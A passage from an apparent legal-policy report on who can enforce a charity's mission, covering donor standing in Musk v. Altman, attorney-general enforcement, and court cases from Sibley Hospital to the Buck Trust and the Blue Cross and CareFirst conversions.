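The American Law Institute has changed its position on whether donors may sue. Its second Restatement of trust law, published in 1959, allowed suits by the attorney general, a co-trustee or anyone with a special interest, but excluded "the settlor or his heirs" (the settlor is the donor who created the trust). Section 94 of the third Restatement, published in 2012, expressly includes the settlor. The court in *Musk v. Altman* quoted the official comment, which justifies the change by the "reasonable expectations of settlors and the donor public" and the need for better enforcement.

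Courts do not have to follow a Restatement, and OpenAI argued that California courts had never adopted this change. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument and held that Musk had standing as a donor. She reasoned that *Holt* had made the second Restatement part of California law, that the state's courts now turn to the third Restatement for guidance, and that California's Probate Code adopts the common law of trusts as it develops. In her view, the courts did not need to approve the third Restatement phrase by phrase.

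This is a reasonable prediction of what California's highest court would do, but it has less support than the order suggests. The version of the Restatement that *Holt* relied on excluded settlors, and Traynor's remarks about donors' interests were not needed for his decision. Gonzalez Rogers quoted several recent cases, including a 2022 dispute within Narcotics Anonymous. As Severson summarizes it, a regional group sued the organization that held the movement's publications in trust, and lost because the group was not the settlor and the special-interest rule covers only irrevocable charitable trusts. The case shows that California judges consult the third Restatement, but no donor won in it. The Connecticut court in *Herzog* had also cited a 1979 California decision for the opposite rule, that donors cannot sue.

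The Musk trial did not lead to a higher-court ruling on who may sue, because the jury found that he had sued too late. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* describes the issue as unresolved. The group, which campaigns for donors, has introduced a model bill in several states that would give donors a clear right to sue. A Delaware court might have been less willing than a California court to let Musk sue. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and *Herzog* quotes a 1979 Delaware decision that the attorney general has "exclusive power" to enforce charitable trusts.

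### Members, beneficiaries and relators

Some charities have members, who vote on matters such as the choice of directors. In California, a member can sue on the charity's behalf after asking the board to act or explaining why there was no point in asking. The plaintiff must also have been a member when the disputed events took place. A suit to remove a director may need as many as twenty members to join. But a charity need not have members, and in some the directors are the only members, as was true of the Prebys foundation and of OpenAI under its first bylaws.

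The people a charity serves are usually in the weakest position to sue. In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), a case about art museums, the California Court of Appeal stated the usual rule that private plaintiffs need a "special and definite interest" in the trust. Even a long connection with an institution may not be enough. Steinmetz's *Contract Law Appellate Court Opinion* describes a suit by two Yale alumni who claimed the university had exceeded its legal powers. The trial judge ruled that they lacked standing because Yale's charter had not been written to give them enforceable rights, and they appealed. If graduates have this much difficulty enforcing their own university's charter, a person whose only connection to a charity is belonging to "humanity" has very little chance.

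Anyone without standing can ask the AG for permission to sue as a relator. Guerrero describes the process in California. The applicant files a proposed complaint with the AG and sends a copy to the charity or its directors, who have 15 days to object. If the AG grants permission, the applicant must post a $500 undertaking and guarantee all the costs of the case. The AG can rewrite the complaint, take over the lawsuit or drop it at any stage.

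Relators therefore pay for a case that somebody else controls, and they may not be able to recover their legal fees even if they win. The process also doesn't save the AG much work, since the office has to review each application and then monitor the lawsuit. It is most useful when the AG agrees with a complaint but lacks the money to pursue it. It is unlikely to help when the AG has already decided that the charity did nothing wrong, as in *Holt*.

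### Should the attorney general have a near-monopoly?

The usual argument for restricting private suits is that charities would otherwise spend their money on lawyers. A large charity may have thousands of donors, and some will always dislike what it does. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on California law, describes the danger of harassing litigation "from any minor donor". Having a single person speak for the public also has some value, because a charity would have less reason to settle with the attorney general if every donor could reopen the terms.

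These are good reasons to exclude the general public and perhaps small donors, but they are less persuasive for directors and major donors, who are few and easy to identify. Any money these plaintiffs recover normally goes to the charity, which also gives them less incentive to bring a nuisance suit.

The argument on the other side is that AGs have too few staff to enforce charitable purposes alone. California had more than 110,000 registered charities in 2021, with assets of over $850 billion, and the state's AG told the court in *Turner* that he could not "work alone". Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute surveyed state charity offices in 2016 and counted fewer than 400 full-time staff nationwide. An office with two or three lawyers will mostly pursue theft and fraudulent fundraising, where the harm is plain and the evidence is in the accounts. A dispute over whether a wealthy, well-advised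 charity has drifted from a broad mission takes far more work, and the AG could easily lose.

In December 2025 Poornima Ramarao proposed a California ballot initiative that would extend enforcement well beyond directors and donors. It is aimed at research charities that convert to for-profit status. The amended text, the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (2026), describes existing enforcement as "insufficient in practice". It would create a seven-member state board to oversee these charities' missions, along with incentives for private enforcement, and it specifically covers missions to benefit "humanity" or "the public".

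Politics can also affect an AG's decisions, since most are elected. One of the lower courts in Turner's case acknowledged that political concerns may discourage an AG from investigating "respectable trustees". They can also push an AG into action, as they may have done in Pennsylvania in 2002. The trustees of a school for needy children in Hershey controlled the chocolate company Hershey Foods, and much of the school's wealth was in its shares. They decided to look for a buyer so that they could diversify the school's investments. Local people feared for their jobs. The AG, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, won an injunction against the sale from a local court. The trustees abandoned the plan that September.

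Brody has criticized the intervention as parochial. She thinks an AG should act only when trustees breach their duties. Fisher's defenders reply that Milton Hershey had built the company, the town and the school together, so the trustees could not treat the company as just another investment. Pennsylvania's legislature took a similar view and soon passed a law requiring trustees to consider how selling such an asset would affect the local community.

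Brody's argument is stronger, at least by the standard in *Holt*. The trust existed to educate children, and they would have been safer if their school had not depended so heavily on one company. Fisher considered what would be good for the public, much as California's AG had forty years earlier, but he should have considered what would serve the trust's purpose. Wider standing would have done little to prevent this, because the trustees already had the right to fight the injunction and chose to give up. The difficulty would be greater with a mission to benefit all of humanity, because the official who enforces it answers to the voters of a single state, and they may have a strong interest in keeping a large AI company there.

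## How far judges defer to directors, and what lawsuits have won

A plaintiff with standing must still persuade the judge that the directors did something a court should correct. Judges look closely at deals in which a director had a personal stake and at money that went to the wrong people. They are much slower to intervene when the plaintiff disagrees with an honest decision by the directors about the charity's work, because the business judgment rule protects such decisions.

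The difference exists partly because a judge can compare an expense claim with a receipt but has no special ability to decide whether a city needs a hospital more than it needs clinics. Most charity directors are also unpaid, and many might refuse to serve if they could lose their savings over an honest mistake.

### Sibley Hospital: idle money and friendly banks

In the early 1970s, patients of Sibley Memorial Hospital in Washington, D.C., sued several of its trustees. The trustees held positions at banks and other firms that did business with the hospital, and the patients accused them of conspiring to enrich those firms. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries*, the federal judge, Gesell (1974), found that two officers had run the hospital almost alone from the early 1950s until 1968. The board had created a finance committee and an investment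 committee in 1960, but neither met until 1971. That year, the treasurer was keeping more than a third of the nearly $4 million available for investment in checking accounts. One of these accounts paid no interest and had once held about $1 million.

Gesell first had to decide whether to judge the trustees by trust law or corporate law. Under trust law, a trustee is liable for simple negligence and may not delegate investment decisions. Under corporate law, a director often has to be grossly negligent before a court will impose liability, and may delegate decisions but must supervise the people who make them. Gesell chose the corporate standard because the trustees of a large hospital run a business as well as manage a fund. He was a little stricter about conflicts of interest, requiring a trustee with a stake in a deal to disclose that stake and also to stay out of the decision.

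The patients failed to prove a conspiracy. The treasurer had chosen the banks himself, and the terms of the hospital's mortgage were fair. But every trustee on trial had neglected to supervise the investments, and each had at some point approved business with a firm he was connected to. One had urged a committee to hire his own investment company.

The patients asked Gesell to remove the trustees, make them pay damages, and ban the hospital from doing business with trustees' firms. He refused all three requests. The trustees had not profited personally, the hospital had already corrected many of the problems, and no court in the District had explained these duties before. He had also certified the patients as a class only to seek orders and declarations, which was a procedural obstacle to damages. He did order the board to adopt a written investment policy. For five years, trustees were to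 receive, before each board meeting, a list of all business with firms connected to trustees or officers. Every new trustee had to read his opinion.

Sibley's trustees had therefore breached their duties but paid nothing, even though the case was about money, which courts supposedly police well. No one disputed the hospital's mission, and Gesell thought its care was "superior".

### Manhattan Eye: one sale and two standards

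Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, founded in 1869, was among the leading specialty hospitals in the United States. In October 1998, most of its doctors wrote to the board about a "crisis" in the hospital's management. The board's president, Lindsay Herkness, asked a senior surgeon to get the letter withdrawn. According to the surgeon, Herkness threatened to sell the hospital if the doctors gave him a hard time. Herkness testified that he did not recall mentioning a sale.

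In January 1999 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center, offered to buy the hospital. The board hired an investment bank to advise it, and agreed to pay the bank a fixed fee plus 1% of the value of any deal. By May the board had accepted $41 million from Sloan Kettering and a property developer, who planned a breast cancer center and an apartment building. The hospital's own appraiser had valued the property at $46 million to $55 million and expected a sale to take about a year. The board intended to close the hospital and open clinics in poorer parts of the city, a plan it had not studied.

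The doctors sued in May to stop the sale. Justice Bernard Fried dismissed their case because they lacked standing. He added that, even if he could review the board's decision, he could not conclude that it was irrational, made in bad faith or a violation of the business judgment rule. About six months later, he refused to let the board complete the sale.

The main reason for the change was that Fried was now applying a different test. New York law required a charity to get a court's approval before selling substantially all its assets. Fried (1999) explained in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* that the hospital had to satisfy him that the terms were "fair and reasonable" and that the sale would promote its purposes. In May the doctors had to show that the board had acted improperly, whereas in December the board had to justify its plan. By then Fried had also heard thirteen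 days of evidence, so he knew far more about how the board had reached its decision.

The hospital failed both parts of the test. The investment bank had told the board that the hospital was worthless as a business, but two other hospital groups wanted to keep it open. Continuum Health Partners offered to cover the hospital's losses for five years and invest $10 million, later raised to $15 million. Lenox Hill Hospital offered at least $3 million a year for ten years. The bank never gave the board a full account of Continuum's offer, and its representative refused to attend a meeting with Continuum after learning that the attorney general's staff would be there.

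Under its certificate of incorporation, the hospital's purposes were to run a hospital and teach doctors. The board argued that clinics also counted as a hospital under state health law. Fried called this "sophistry", partly because the board had authorized an amendment to the certificate to cover the clinics. Fried thought the directors had decided to sell the building and then looked for a purpose to justify the sale, when they should first have decided whether the hospital needed a new purpose.

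Lenox Hill took over the hospital in March 2000 and kept it at its old address. The developer then sued for its expenses under a contract clause that required the hospital to reimburse the two buyers up to $1.6 million if regulators or the court blocked the sale. New York's highest court ruled that such a clause had to pass the same test as the sale. In *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear, & Throat Hosp* (Fried, 2006), the judge found that the clause failed the test, and the hospital owed nothing. This makes it harder for a charity's board to protect a doubtful deal by making its rejection expensive.

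### Is there a duty of obedience?

Fried's 1999 opinion is an important source for the duty of obedience, which only some states recognize. He concluded that the duty requires a board to try first to preserve the original mission, and to treat abandoning it as "a carefully chosen option of last resort".

The opinion gives the duty of obedience only limited support. Fried took his definition from a textbook on New York nonprofit law and acknowledged that no reported decision under the asset-sale statute had discussed obedience. He used the duty to interpret the requirement that a sale promote the charity's purposes. The published opinion does not formally find that the directors breached the duty, although in 2006 Fried described his earlier ruling as if it had. No director had to pay anything in either case. Manhattan Eye is therefore a good precedent for blocking a transaction but a poor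 one for holding directors personally liable for changing a charity's direction.

A separate duty of obedience matters most when directors have been careful and honest. Suppose the directors of an eye hospital spend two years studying clinics and hire independent advisers, then close the hospital and earn nothing from the change. Without a duty of obedience, the attorney general might have no breach to allege.

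But "last resort" could be a dangerous standard for a charity that is losing money. Manhattan Eye's finance chief had forecast a loss of $3.4 million to $6.4 million for 1999. If no other hospital had come forward, a board that kept the hospital open for several more years might have had little left for eye patients or for clinics. Fried asked for "all reasonable efforts" to preserve the mission. Because this board had ignored two rescuers, he did not have to decide how long a board must keep trying.

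The duty may also be unnecessary if the duty of loyalty already includes faithfulness to a charity's purposes, as the American Law Institute holds. The Manhattan Eye board would probably have failed the Institute's test too. The result seems to have depended less on the name of the duty than on the statute that required the board to justify its plan to a judge.

### The Trump Foundation: misused control

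In the next two cases, people misused a charity they ran. In June 2018 New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation and its directors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge orders Trump to pay $2 million for charity foundation misuse* (2019), the suit alleged that Trump and his family had run the foundation as an extension of his businesses and presidential campaign. The central event was a fundraiser in Iowa for veterans' charities, held shortly before the state's 2016 caucuses. Money raised there passed through the foundation, but Trump's campaign staff planned the event and handed out the money.

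The parties settled most of the case. The foundation agreed to dissolve under court supervision and give its remaining money, about $1.7 million, to other charities. Axios' *Trump pays charities $2M to resolve foundation funds misuse lawsuit* (2019) reported that Trump made 19 admissions about his misuse of the foundation. He also accepted restrictions on serving other New York charities, and his children who had sat on the board had to take training in directors' duties.

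The attorney general asked for $2.8 million, but Judge Saliann Scarpulla ordered Trump to pay $2 million, which went to eight charities. According to Courthouse News Service, she took into account that the money from Iowa had eventually reached charities. DW's *Trump fined $2 million for charity fund misuse* (2019) reported that Trump said the foundation had committed only "small technical violations".

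His argument has some force if the only question is whether veterans benefited. But a charity's directors must control its money themselves and use it for the charity's purposes. Scarpulla found a breach because Trump had let his campaign control the foundation's money for the campaign's advantage, so she did not have to decide whether the foundation had chosen good charities.

### The National Rifle Association: repayment without dissolution

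The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group with millions of members, is a New York nonprofit corporation. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, sued it and four current or former officers in August 2020. She alleged, among other things, that it had spent more than $1 million over four years on private flights that did not carry its leader, Wayne LaPierre. Some passengers were his relatives. She asked the court to make the officers repay the money and to dissolve the NRA.

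In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the claims seeking dissolution in *People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association*. New York's courts have required harm to the public for dissolution since an 1890 case against a sugar company that had joined a monopoly. A more recent ruling required a "grave, substantial and continuing abuse, involving a public rather than a private right". Courts had applied this standard to companies that defrauded customers on a large scale and to organizations that existed mainly as a cover for illegal acts. The NRA, by contrast, was the main victim of its officers' alleged spending. Cohen reasoned that repayment and new leadership could remedy the harm, and that dissolving the group might affect its members' freedom of speech and assembly.

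If stealing a charity's money harms the public enough for the attorney general to sue, it is not obvious why the harm becomes private when she asks for dissolution. Cohen's other reason is more convincing. The lawsuit did not claim that the NRA could not do its legitimate work after the officers left, so dissolution would have punished the members for what their leaders did.

The rest of the case went to trial, and in February 2024 a jury found that LaPierre and the former finance chief, Wilson Phillips, had misused the NRA's money. They owed $6.35 million between them, according to an announcement by James's office that The Tactical Wire (2024) reposted. In July Cohen barred LaPierre from paid positions at the NRA for ten years but declined to appoint an independent monitor, Michigan Public (2024) reported. He wanted more assurance that the NRA would reform, and told the two sides to negotiate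 the details.

His final judgment in December required 13 reforms and rejected seven others, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The NRA had to hire a court-approved compliance consultant and make its board elections more transparent. No one who had served on the audit committee between 2014 and 2022 could stay on it, according to Newsday. The NRA needed the court's permission for any deal over LaPierre's debt, according to ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant* (2024). Otherwise, a friendly board could have forgiven what he owed. An appeals court later upheld the judgment against LaPierre, including an order to repay $4.3 million, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *NY Court Upholds $4.3M Judgment Against LaPierre*.

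After more than four years of litigation, no court had considered whether the NRA was pursuing its purposes well, and James could win without raising that question. The NRA's bylaws commit it to promoting "public safety", which people on opposite sides of the gun debate would interpret very differently.

### Cooper Union: free tuition

Cooper Union is a college of art, architecture and engineering in New York City. The industrialist Peter Cooper founded it in 1859 to educate working people, and for more than a century it charged its undergraduates no tuition. By 2013 it was running large deficits, partly because it had borrowed $175 million several years earlier and built an expensive new building. The trustees voted to charge tuition, starting with students who entered in the fall of 2014.

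A group of professors, students and alumni sued, arguing that Cooper's founding documents required the college to be free. The attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, opened an investigation into how the trustees had managed the college's finances. All sides settled in September 2015, so no judge decided whether the founding documents required free tuition. The college could keep charging tuition, but its board had to accept an independent financial monitor, give students seats on the board, and create a committee to plan a return to free education.

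The results came slowly. In 2018 the board adopted a ten-year plan to restore full-tuition scholarships for all undergraduates. In 2024, with the help of gifts from alumni, the college announced that seniors would pay no tuition for the next four years. By then, some students had completed their entire degrees under the tuition policy. The settlement did not protect those students, but it made the trustees plan for free education, and the monitor could check whether the trustees were saving enough to pay for it.

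### Remedies

| Case | Wrong alleged | Proof | Order or settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sibley Hospital (1974) | Conspiracy to enrich trustees' banks; neglect; self-dealing | No conspiracy; failure to supervise; votes on deals with trustees' own firms | Investment policy and five years of disclosure; no removal or damages |
| Manhattan Eye (1999) | Closing a hospital and selling its buildings to pay for clinics | The hospital could not show that the terms were fair or that the sale served its purposes | Sale refused |
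| Trump Foundation (2018–19) | Use of a charity for business and politics | Breach of fiduciary duty, with 19 admissions | $2 million payment; dissolution and restrictions on future charity work by agreement |
| NRA (2020–24) | Personal spending and poor oversight | Misuse of money and violations of state law | Repayment, ten-year bar, consultant and governance reforms; no dissolution or monitor |
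| Cooper Union (2015) | Charging tuition in breach of the founder's terms | No ruling | Tuition continued; monitor, student trustees and a plan to end tuition by agreement |

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, protects a mission best if it comes early. Refusing to approve a sale has much the same effect. Manhattan Eye's board had closed its training program for young doctors before the hearing, and had hoped to get permission to close the hospital too. Fried noted that if the hospital had closed first, a ruling against the sale could hardly have brought it back.

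Repayment works well when someone took a known amount. LaPierre's flights had prices, and the money goes back to the NRA. The harm from a change of mission is much harder to price. If Manhattan Eye had closed, a court could have calculated how far below value the board had sold the building, but not what the city had lost when the hospital's eye surgeons dispersed.

A court can remove directors it cannot trust, but their successors may well continue the same policy. Gesell thought removal too harsh for trustees who were old or ill and would soon leave anyway. Removal made more sense at the NRA, where LaPierre and his allies had controlled the organization for decades.

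A monitor can keep watching a board after the lawsuit ends, which is attractive when a court doubts that the board will keep its promises. But the arrangement gives an outsider influence over a private organization, and the charity usually pays the monitor's bill. Outside influence is a particular concern with a political group such as the NRA, whose critics include the official asking for the monitor. Cooper Union's monitor had a narrower task, because the trustees had agreed to aim for free tuition and the monitor could compare their budgets with that goal.

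Dissolution is usually a poor way to rescue a mission, because it ends the organization carrying out that mission. It made sense for the Trump Foundation, which mainly gave money away, because other charities could do the same with what was left. But a court that dissolved a hospital or a university would break up the staff whose expertise made the money useful.

### Do courts police money and ignore mission?

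Lawyers sometimes say that courts police a charity's money but leave its mission to the directors. The Trump Foundation and NRA cases fit this description. Sibley fits it less well, because Gesell required very little of the trustees after finding that they had mishandled money.

Manhattan Eye is the best evidence against it. Nobody had stolen anything, and Fried did not find that any director stood to profit from the sale. He blocked it largely because the board was giving up the hospital's purpose. He could do so only because the plan involved selling the buildings, which triggered a statute that put the burden of proof on the board. His ruling in May suggests that the board would probably have won without the statute, though he had less evidence then and had already decided that the doctors lacked standing. If the board had kept the buildings and slowly shifted its budget from surgery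 to clinics, it might never have needed a judge's approval.

The Cooper Union case is weaker evidence, because it produced no ruling and the college went on charging tuition. But it shows that an attorney general can win concessions over mission even when the founder's documents leave room for argument. The case also involved money, since the trustees' borrowing had helped cause the deficits, and Schneiderman could investigate that as well as their decision to end free education.

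In both cases, as in *Queen of Angels*, the charity was giving up something specific that anyone could check. Courts and attorneys general sometimes enforce a mission, but mostly when a charity stops doing a particular thing it was founded to do. They have the best chance of succeeding when the change requires a large transaction that someone must approve. No judge in the five cases was asked to decide whether a charity that was still doing its work was doing enough good.

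### The cases that never reach a judge

Published opinions give a distorted picture of enforcement because so many disputes end before a judge rules. In Manhattan Eye, for example, a lawyer in the attorney general's office wrote to ask for a draft of the court papers two days after the *New York Times* reported that the hospital was for sale. According to Fried, she called it "common practice" to review such plans before a charity filed them. Her colleagues sent increasingly strong warnings in June and July, and by July 30 they were saying the attorney general would have to oppose the sale unless the board changed course.

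If the directors had given in after the second letter and accepted Lenox Hill's offer, the hospital would have stayed open under the same new owner, but there would be no court opinion. A count of court decisions would have shown no enforcement. Fried remarked on the lack of precedent for a sale of this kind. Such plans may have been rare, or other boards may have backed down after a letter or a meeting.

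Counting court decisions therefore understates how often attorneys general protect charitable purposes, probably more so for disputes about mission than for theft. A board that gets a warning can drop a plan it has not yet carried out, often without anyone outside knowing. Stolen money still has to be recovered, and an attorney general who recovers it has good reason to announce the recovery.

An attorney general who decides not to object to a plan usually leaves no court opinion either. The public learned that California's attorney general approved of the osteopathic college's plans only because three trustees sued without his permission. The cases that reach judgment are also unusual because both sides thought litigation was worth the cost. Plaintiffs' win rate in them is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an attorney general challenged a typical board.

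## Changing a purpose and converting a charity into a business

A board sometimes has good reason to give up its charity's original purpose. The disease the charity fights may disappear, or its hospital may need more money than donors will give. The board can ask a court to change the purpose, or it can sell the business to a company and dedicate the proceeds to charity. In either case, a judge or an official usually reviews the plan first.

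### Cy pres and administrative deviation

Cy pres (Norman French for "as near as possible") is a court's power to redirect charitable property to a similar purpose when trustees can no longer sensibly carry out the original one. Suppose that in 1920 a woman left money in trust to run a tuberculosis sanatorium in her county, which now has almost no tuberculosis. *The Buck Trust* (Dale 1987) quotes the traditional American test from the second Restatement of trust law. Under that test, her trustees must show that running the sanatorium has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and that she had a more general wish to give to charity, not just to this sanatorium. If they prove both, the court can apply the money to another purpose within that general wish, such as a clinic for lung disease.

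Many states have relaxed this test. The Maine Legislature's *§413. Cy pres*, which follows a model law on trusts, adds a fourth ground, that the purpose has become "wasteful". Under it, courts also presume that the donor had the general wish, so the trustees need not prove it. The court must still choose a use consistent with the donor's charitable purposes. It could not send the sanatorium's money to an opera house merely because the opera needed it.

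The trustees have to notify the AG. Any co-trustees take part in the case too, and the judge may let other interested groups join.

Administrative deviation changes how trustees pursue a purpose, not the purpose itself. Magallanes's *Beyond Donor Intent* describes it as a modification for cases where the purpose remains practical. If the 1920 will told the trustees to invest only in railway bonds, they could ask a court to let them buy other investments while the sanatorium stayed open. *Wyoming Statutes Title 4. Trusts § 4-10-413* (FindLaw) allows a court to change an administrative term that has become impracticable or wasteful, or that impairs the trust's administration. When circumstances have changed in ways the donor did not expect, the court should follow the donor's "probable intention" as far as it can.

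It can be hard to say which doctrine applies when a donor has named a place. Moving the sanatorium to the next county might be a better way to treat the same patients, or it might take the gift away from the people the donor meant to help.

### The Buck Trust: charity in a rich county

Beryl Buck, a childless widow who lived in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975. Her will left the rest of her estate, after other gifts, to care for "the needy in Marin County" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. She had signed five wills since 1961, and each limited the money to Marin. She chose the San Francisco Foundation, which made grants in five Bay Area counties, to distribute it.

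Her main asset was stock in a small oil company, which her estate valued at about $11.7 million for tax purposes. In 1979 Shell bought the stock for $253 million. By early 1987, the trust held about $450 million, and Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

Like most community foundations, the Foundation had given itself a "variance power", which let it change the purposes of gifts without going to court. Buck's lawyer and neighbor, John Elliott Cook, later testified that he would not have recommended the Foundation if he had known about this power. Using it required a unanimous vote of the Foundation's distribution committee, but in January 1984 the committee voted four to two in favor, with one abstention.

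The Foundation instead asked a court to apply cy pres so that it could spend part of the trust's income in the other four counties after a three-year transition. It argued that spending everything in Marin had become "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient" because the trust had grown so much and the neighboring counties were so much poorer. It did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs.

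John Simon, a Yale professor who supported the Foundation, argued that philanthropists usually match the area they serve to the size of their fund. By that reasoning, Buck had thought she was making a modest gift to one county, and might have wanted to share her unexpected wealth with its neighbors. Cook was sure she would have kept it in Marin whatever the amount. Buck and her husband had told him to hold on to the stock until it became much more valuable, so the growth was not a complete surprise. The judge, Homer Thompson, agreed with Cook.

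Even if Simon was right about her wishes, the Foundation had to show that following the will was impracticable. Nearly all legal observers doubted that a gift was impracticable simply because it would do more good elsewhere. Thompson refused to hear evidence comparing Marin's needs with those of other counties, so the Foundation had to try to prove that its own grants in Marin had been inefficient, and its staff had to criticize charities they had previously praised. The Foundation's records also weakened its case. In 1983 its director had written that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income. A consultant had told the Foundation that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's needs.

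The AG also opposed the petition, although his office had earlier suggested that Marin might reach a point of charitable "saturation". In July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, the Foundation withdrew its petition and agreed to resign. It now says in *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* that it acted under "tremendous pressure" from groups outside Marin. Some of those groups continued the case without it, so Thompson still had to rule, and in August he held that cy pres did not apply. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees. A new Marin Community Foundation took over the grants under the court's supervision, according to its *Our History*.

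Nobody appealed, so the ruling does not bind other courts. Thompson's approach was still sensible, because there is almost always a needier place than the one a donor chose, and very few restrictions would last if that were enough to change a gift. Critics of a broader test also worry that people would give less if courts could easily rewrite their gifts. Dale knew of no data on this and suggested checking whether giving fell in Britain after a 1960 law greatly expanded cy pres there.

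The will required the trustees to spend the money in Marin, but it did not require the benefits to stay there. In 1987 Thompson held hearings on 21 proposals for large projects that would benefit "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. Judges can therefore work with a purpose this broad when the question is how to spend a fund, but Thompson did not have to decide whether any trustee had failed to serve it.

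Cy pres offers little protection to a mission as broad as benefiting humanity, because the board can change its plans without anyone's approval. A board limited to Marin County, by contrast, has to ask a court before it spends money in Oakland. A board with a broad mission may still need approval to move its business into a for-profit company, because that review depends on the transaction and not on the wording of the purpose.

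### How a conversion works

A conversion moves a charity's business or assets into a for-profit company. A charity may sell its hospitals, for example, to an existing company, or turn itself into a for-profit company and issue shares. Many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers converted in the 1990s and early 2000s, and states developed rules to stop the charities' wealth from passing to private owners.

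Under Maryland law, for example, the state's insurance commissioner may approve a nonprofit health insurer's conversion into a business only if it is in the public interest. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), that standard requires steps to safeguard the value of the charity's assets and to transfer their fair value to a health foundation. The charity's officers and directors may not receive any of that value, or any payment because of the deal except for continuing to work at the new company.

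A nonprofit is hard to value because it has no shares for investors to trade. Much of its value may lie in its name, contracts with doctors and customer list, which its accounts may understate. Its managers may also expect jobs with the buyer, which gives them a reason not to push for a high price.

Competing bids can raise the price a buyer pays for a charity. When the insurer Anthem wanted to take over Colorado's Blue Cross plan in 1999, it first promised at least $100 million for a foundation. After other companies made offers, it paid $155 million, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). But a rival had offered $266 million and then withdrew, partly because the plan's agreement with Anthem penalized the plan for accepting a higher bid.

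The proceeds usually go to a successor foundation with a related purpose. The reasoning is similar to cy pres, in that if a charity can no longer run its hospital, its money should still go toward health. Hahnemann's board had planned to turn the charity itself into such a foundation.

The AG or a specialist regulator reviews the deal and has the most influence before it closes. In North Carolina, for example, a charity must give the AG 30 days' notice before it sells most of its property outside the normal course of its activities, and the AG can take another 30 days to review the sale.

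### Blue Cross of California: from $100 million to $3.2 billion

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint. State regulators approved this without requiring any payment to charity, but later decided that the nonprofit's charitable assets had not been protected. Blue Cross offered $100 million. Gary Mendoza, the state's Commissioner of Corporations, thought this far too little for the value the company had built up as a charity, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*.

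By December 1994, Blue Cross was proposing to give a foundation more than $2 billion (Los Angeles Times, 1994). State regulators required it to dedicate its entire 80% stake in WellPoint to charity. In February 1996, the two companies announced a plan to fund two charities with about $3 billion (Los Angeles Times, *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan*, 1996). Community Catalyst, an advocacy group for health care consumers, put the final amount at over $3.2 billion, 32 times the original offer.

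The amount increased largely because the regulators treated everything Blue Cross owned as already committed to charity, while the company had offered a donation. The remaining issue was how much the assets were worth. The regulators hired independent consultants to advise on that and on how the new foundations should work.

The California HealthCare Foundation started with about $2.1 billion and the California Endowment with about $900 million, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. The attorney general's office required the Endowment to spend a minimum amount in its first years so that it could not just let the money accumulate.

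The public did very well financially from this, but the insurer became an ordinary business with no duty to pursue its old mission. WellPoint later bought Blue Cross plans in other states, and in 2001 agreed to buy CareFirst.

### CareFirst: the regulator says no

CareFirst was the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C. In January 2002 it asked Maryland to let it convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion, a price the companies later raised to $1.37 billion. The state's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the request in March 2003 after hearing more than 100 hours of testimony and obtaining ten expert reports.

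Larsen thought the price was too low. Independent valuations had put CareFirst's worth at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, according to the Maryland General Assembly. The board had invited bids without first getting a formal valuation, and Larsen wrote that the auction "seemed designed to end in a tie". Capital News Service (2003) reported that CareFirst's executives stood to make $119 million from the deal. The proposed bonuses broke the state's ban on rewarding insiders for a conversion, even after the companies revised them.

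Larsen also said that the board had "completely failed to recognize the mission of CareFirst as a nonprofit company" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, 2003). The articles of incorporation of CareFirst's Maryland subsidiary committed it to providing insurance at "minimum cost and expense", but the board had barely discussed what giving up nonprofit status would mean. In 1999 its consultants had advised that the company's growth strategy mattered more than whether it was a nonprofit.

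This is one of the clearest examples of an official holding a board to its purpose, and it resembles the ruling against Manhattan Eye's board. In Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003), advocates welcomed it as an important precedent. But the low price and the bonuses gave Larsen strong grounds to refuse even without the mission. It is less clear whether he would have refused if a careful board had obtained $1.8 billion and its executives had asked for no bonuses.

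The refusal also left the same directors in charge of CareFirst. In a July report to state leaders, the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) found probable cause to believe that CareFirst's officers had already been running it for profit, even though it was a nonprofit. For example, the company had withdrawn from Medicare and Medicaid programs.

Maryland's legislature responded by writing the mission into law, requiring CareFirst to offer affordable and accessible insurance and support health care for uninsured people. The law also required CareFirst to replace its twelve Maryland directors and banned conversion for five years. The national Blue Cross association said this much state control would end CareFirst's right to use the Blue Cross name. A settlement in June 2003 restored that right and kept most of the law.

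The District of Columbia's insurance commissioner then told CareFirst to ignore the Maryland law, since CareFirst also served the District, and Delaware's plan negotiated to regain control of its own board. Another Maryland commissioner still used the law in 2008 to cut the severance pay of CareFirst's former chief executive from $18 million to about $9 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Chief Slashes CareFirst CEO Severance to $9 Million* (2008). But keeping CareFirst to its mission had taken a new statute, new directors and years of supervision, whereas California's regulators could largely step back once the foundations had their money.

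### Health Midwest: a promise with a number in it

Buyers often make promises to get a deal approved, such as investing in the hospitals or keeping certain services open. These promises are hard to enforce after the sale because the attorney general can no longer block it and the charity that negotiated them may no longer exist. Someone else needs the right to sue and a clear standard to apply.

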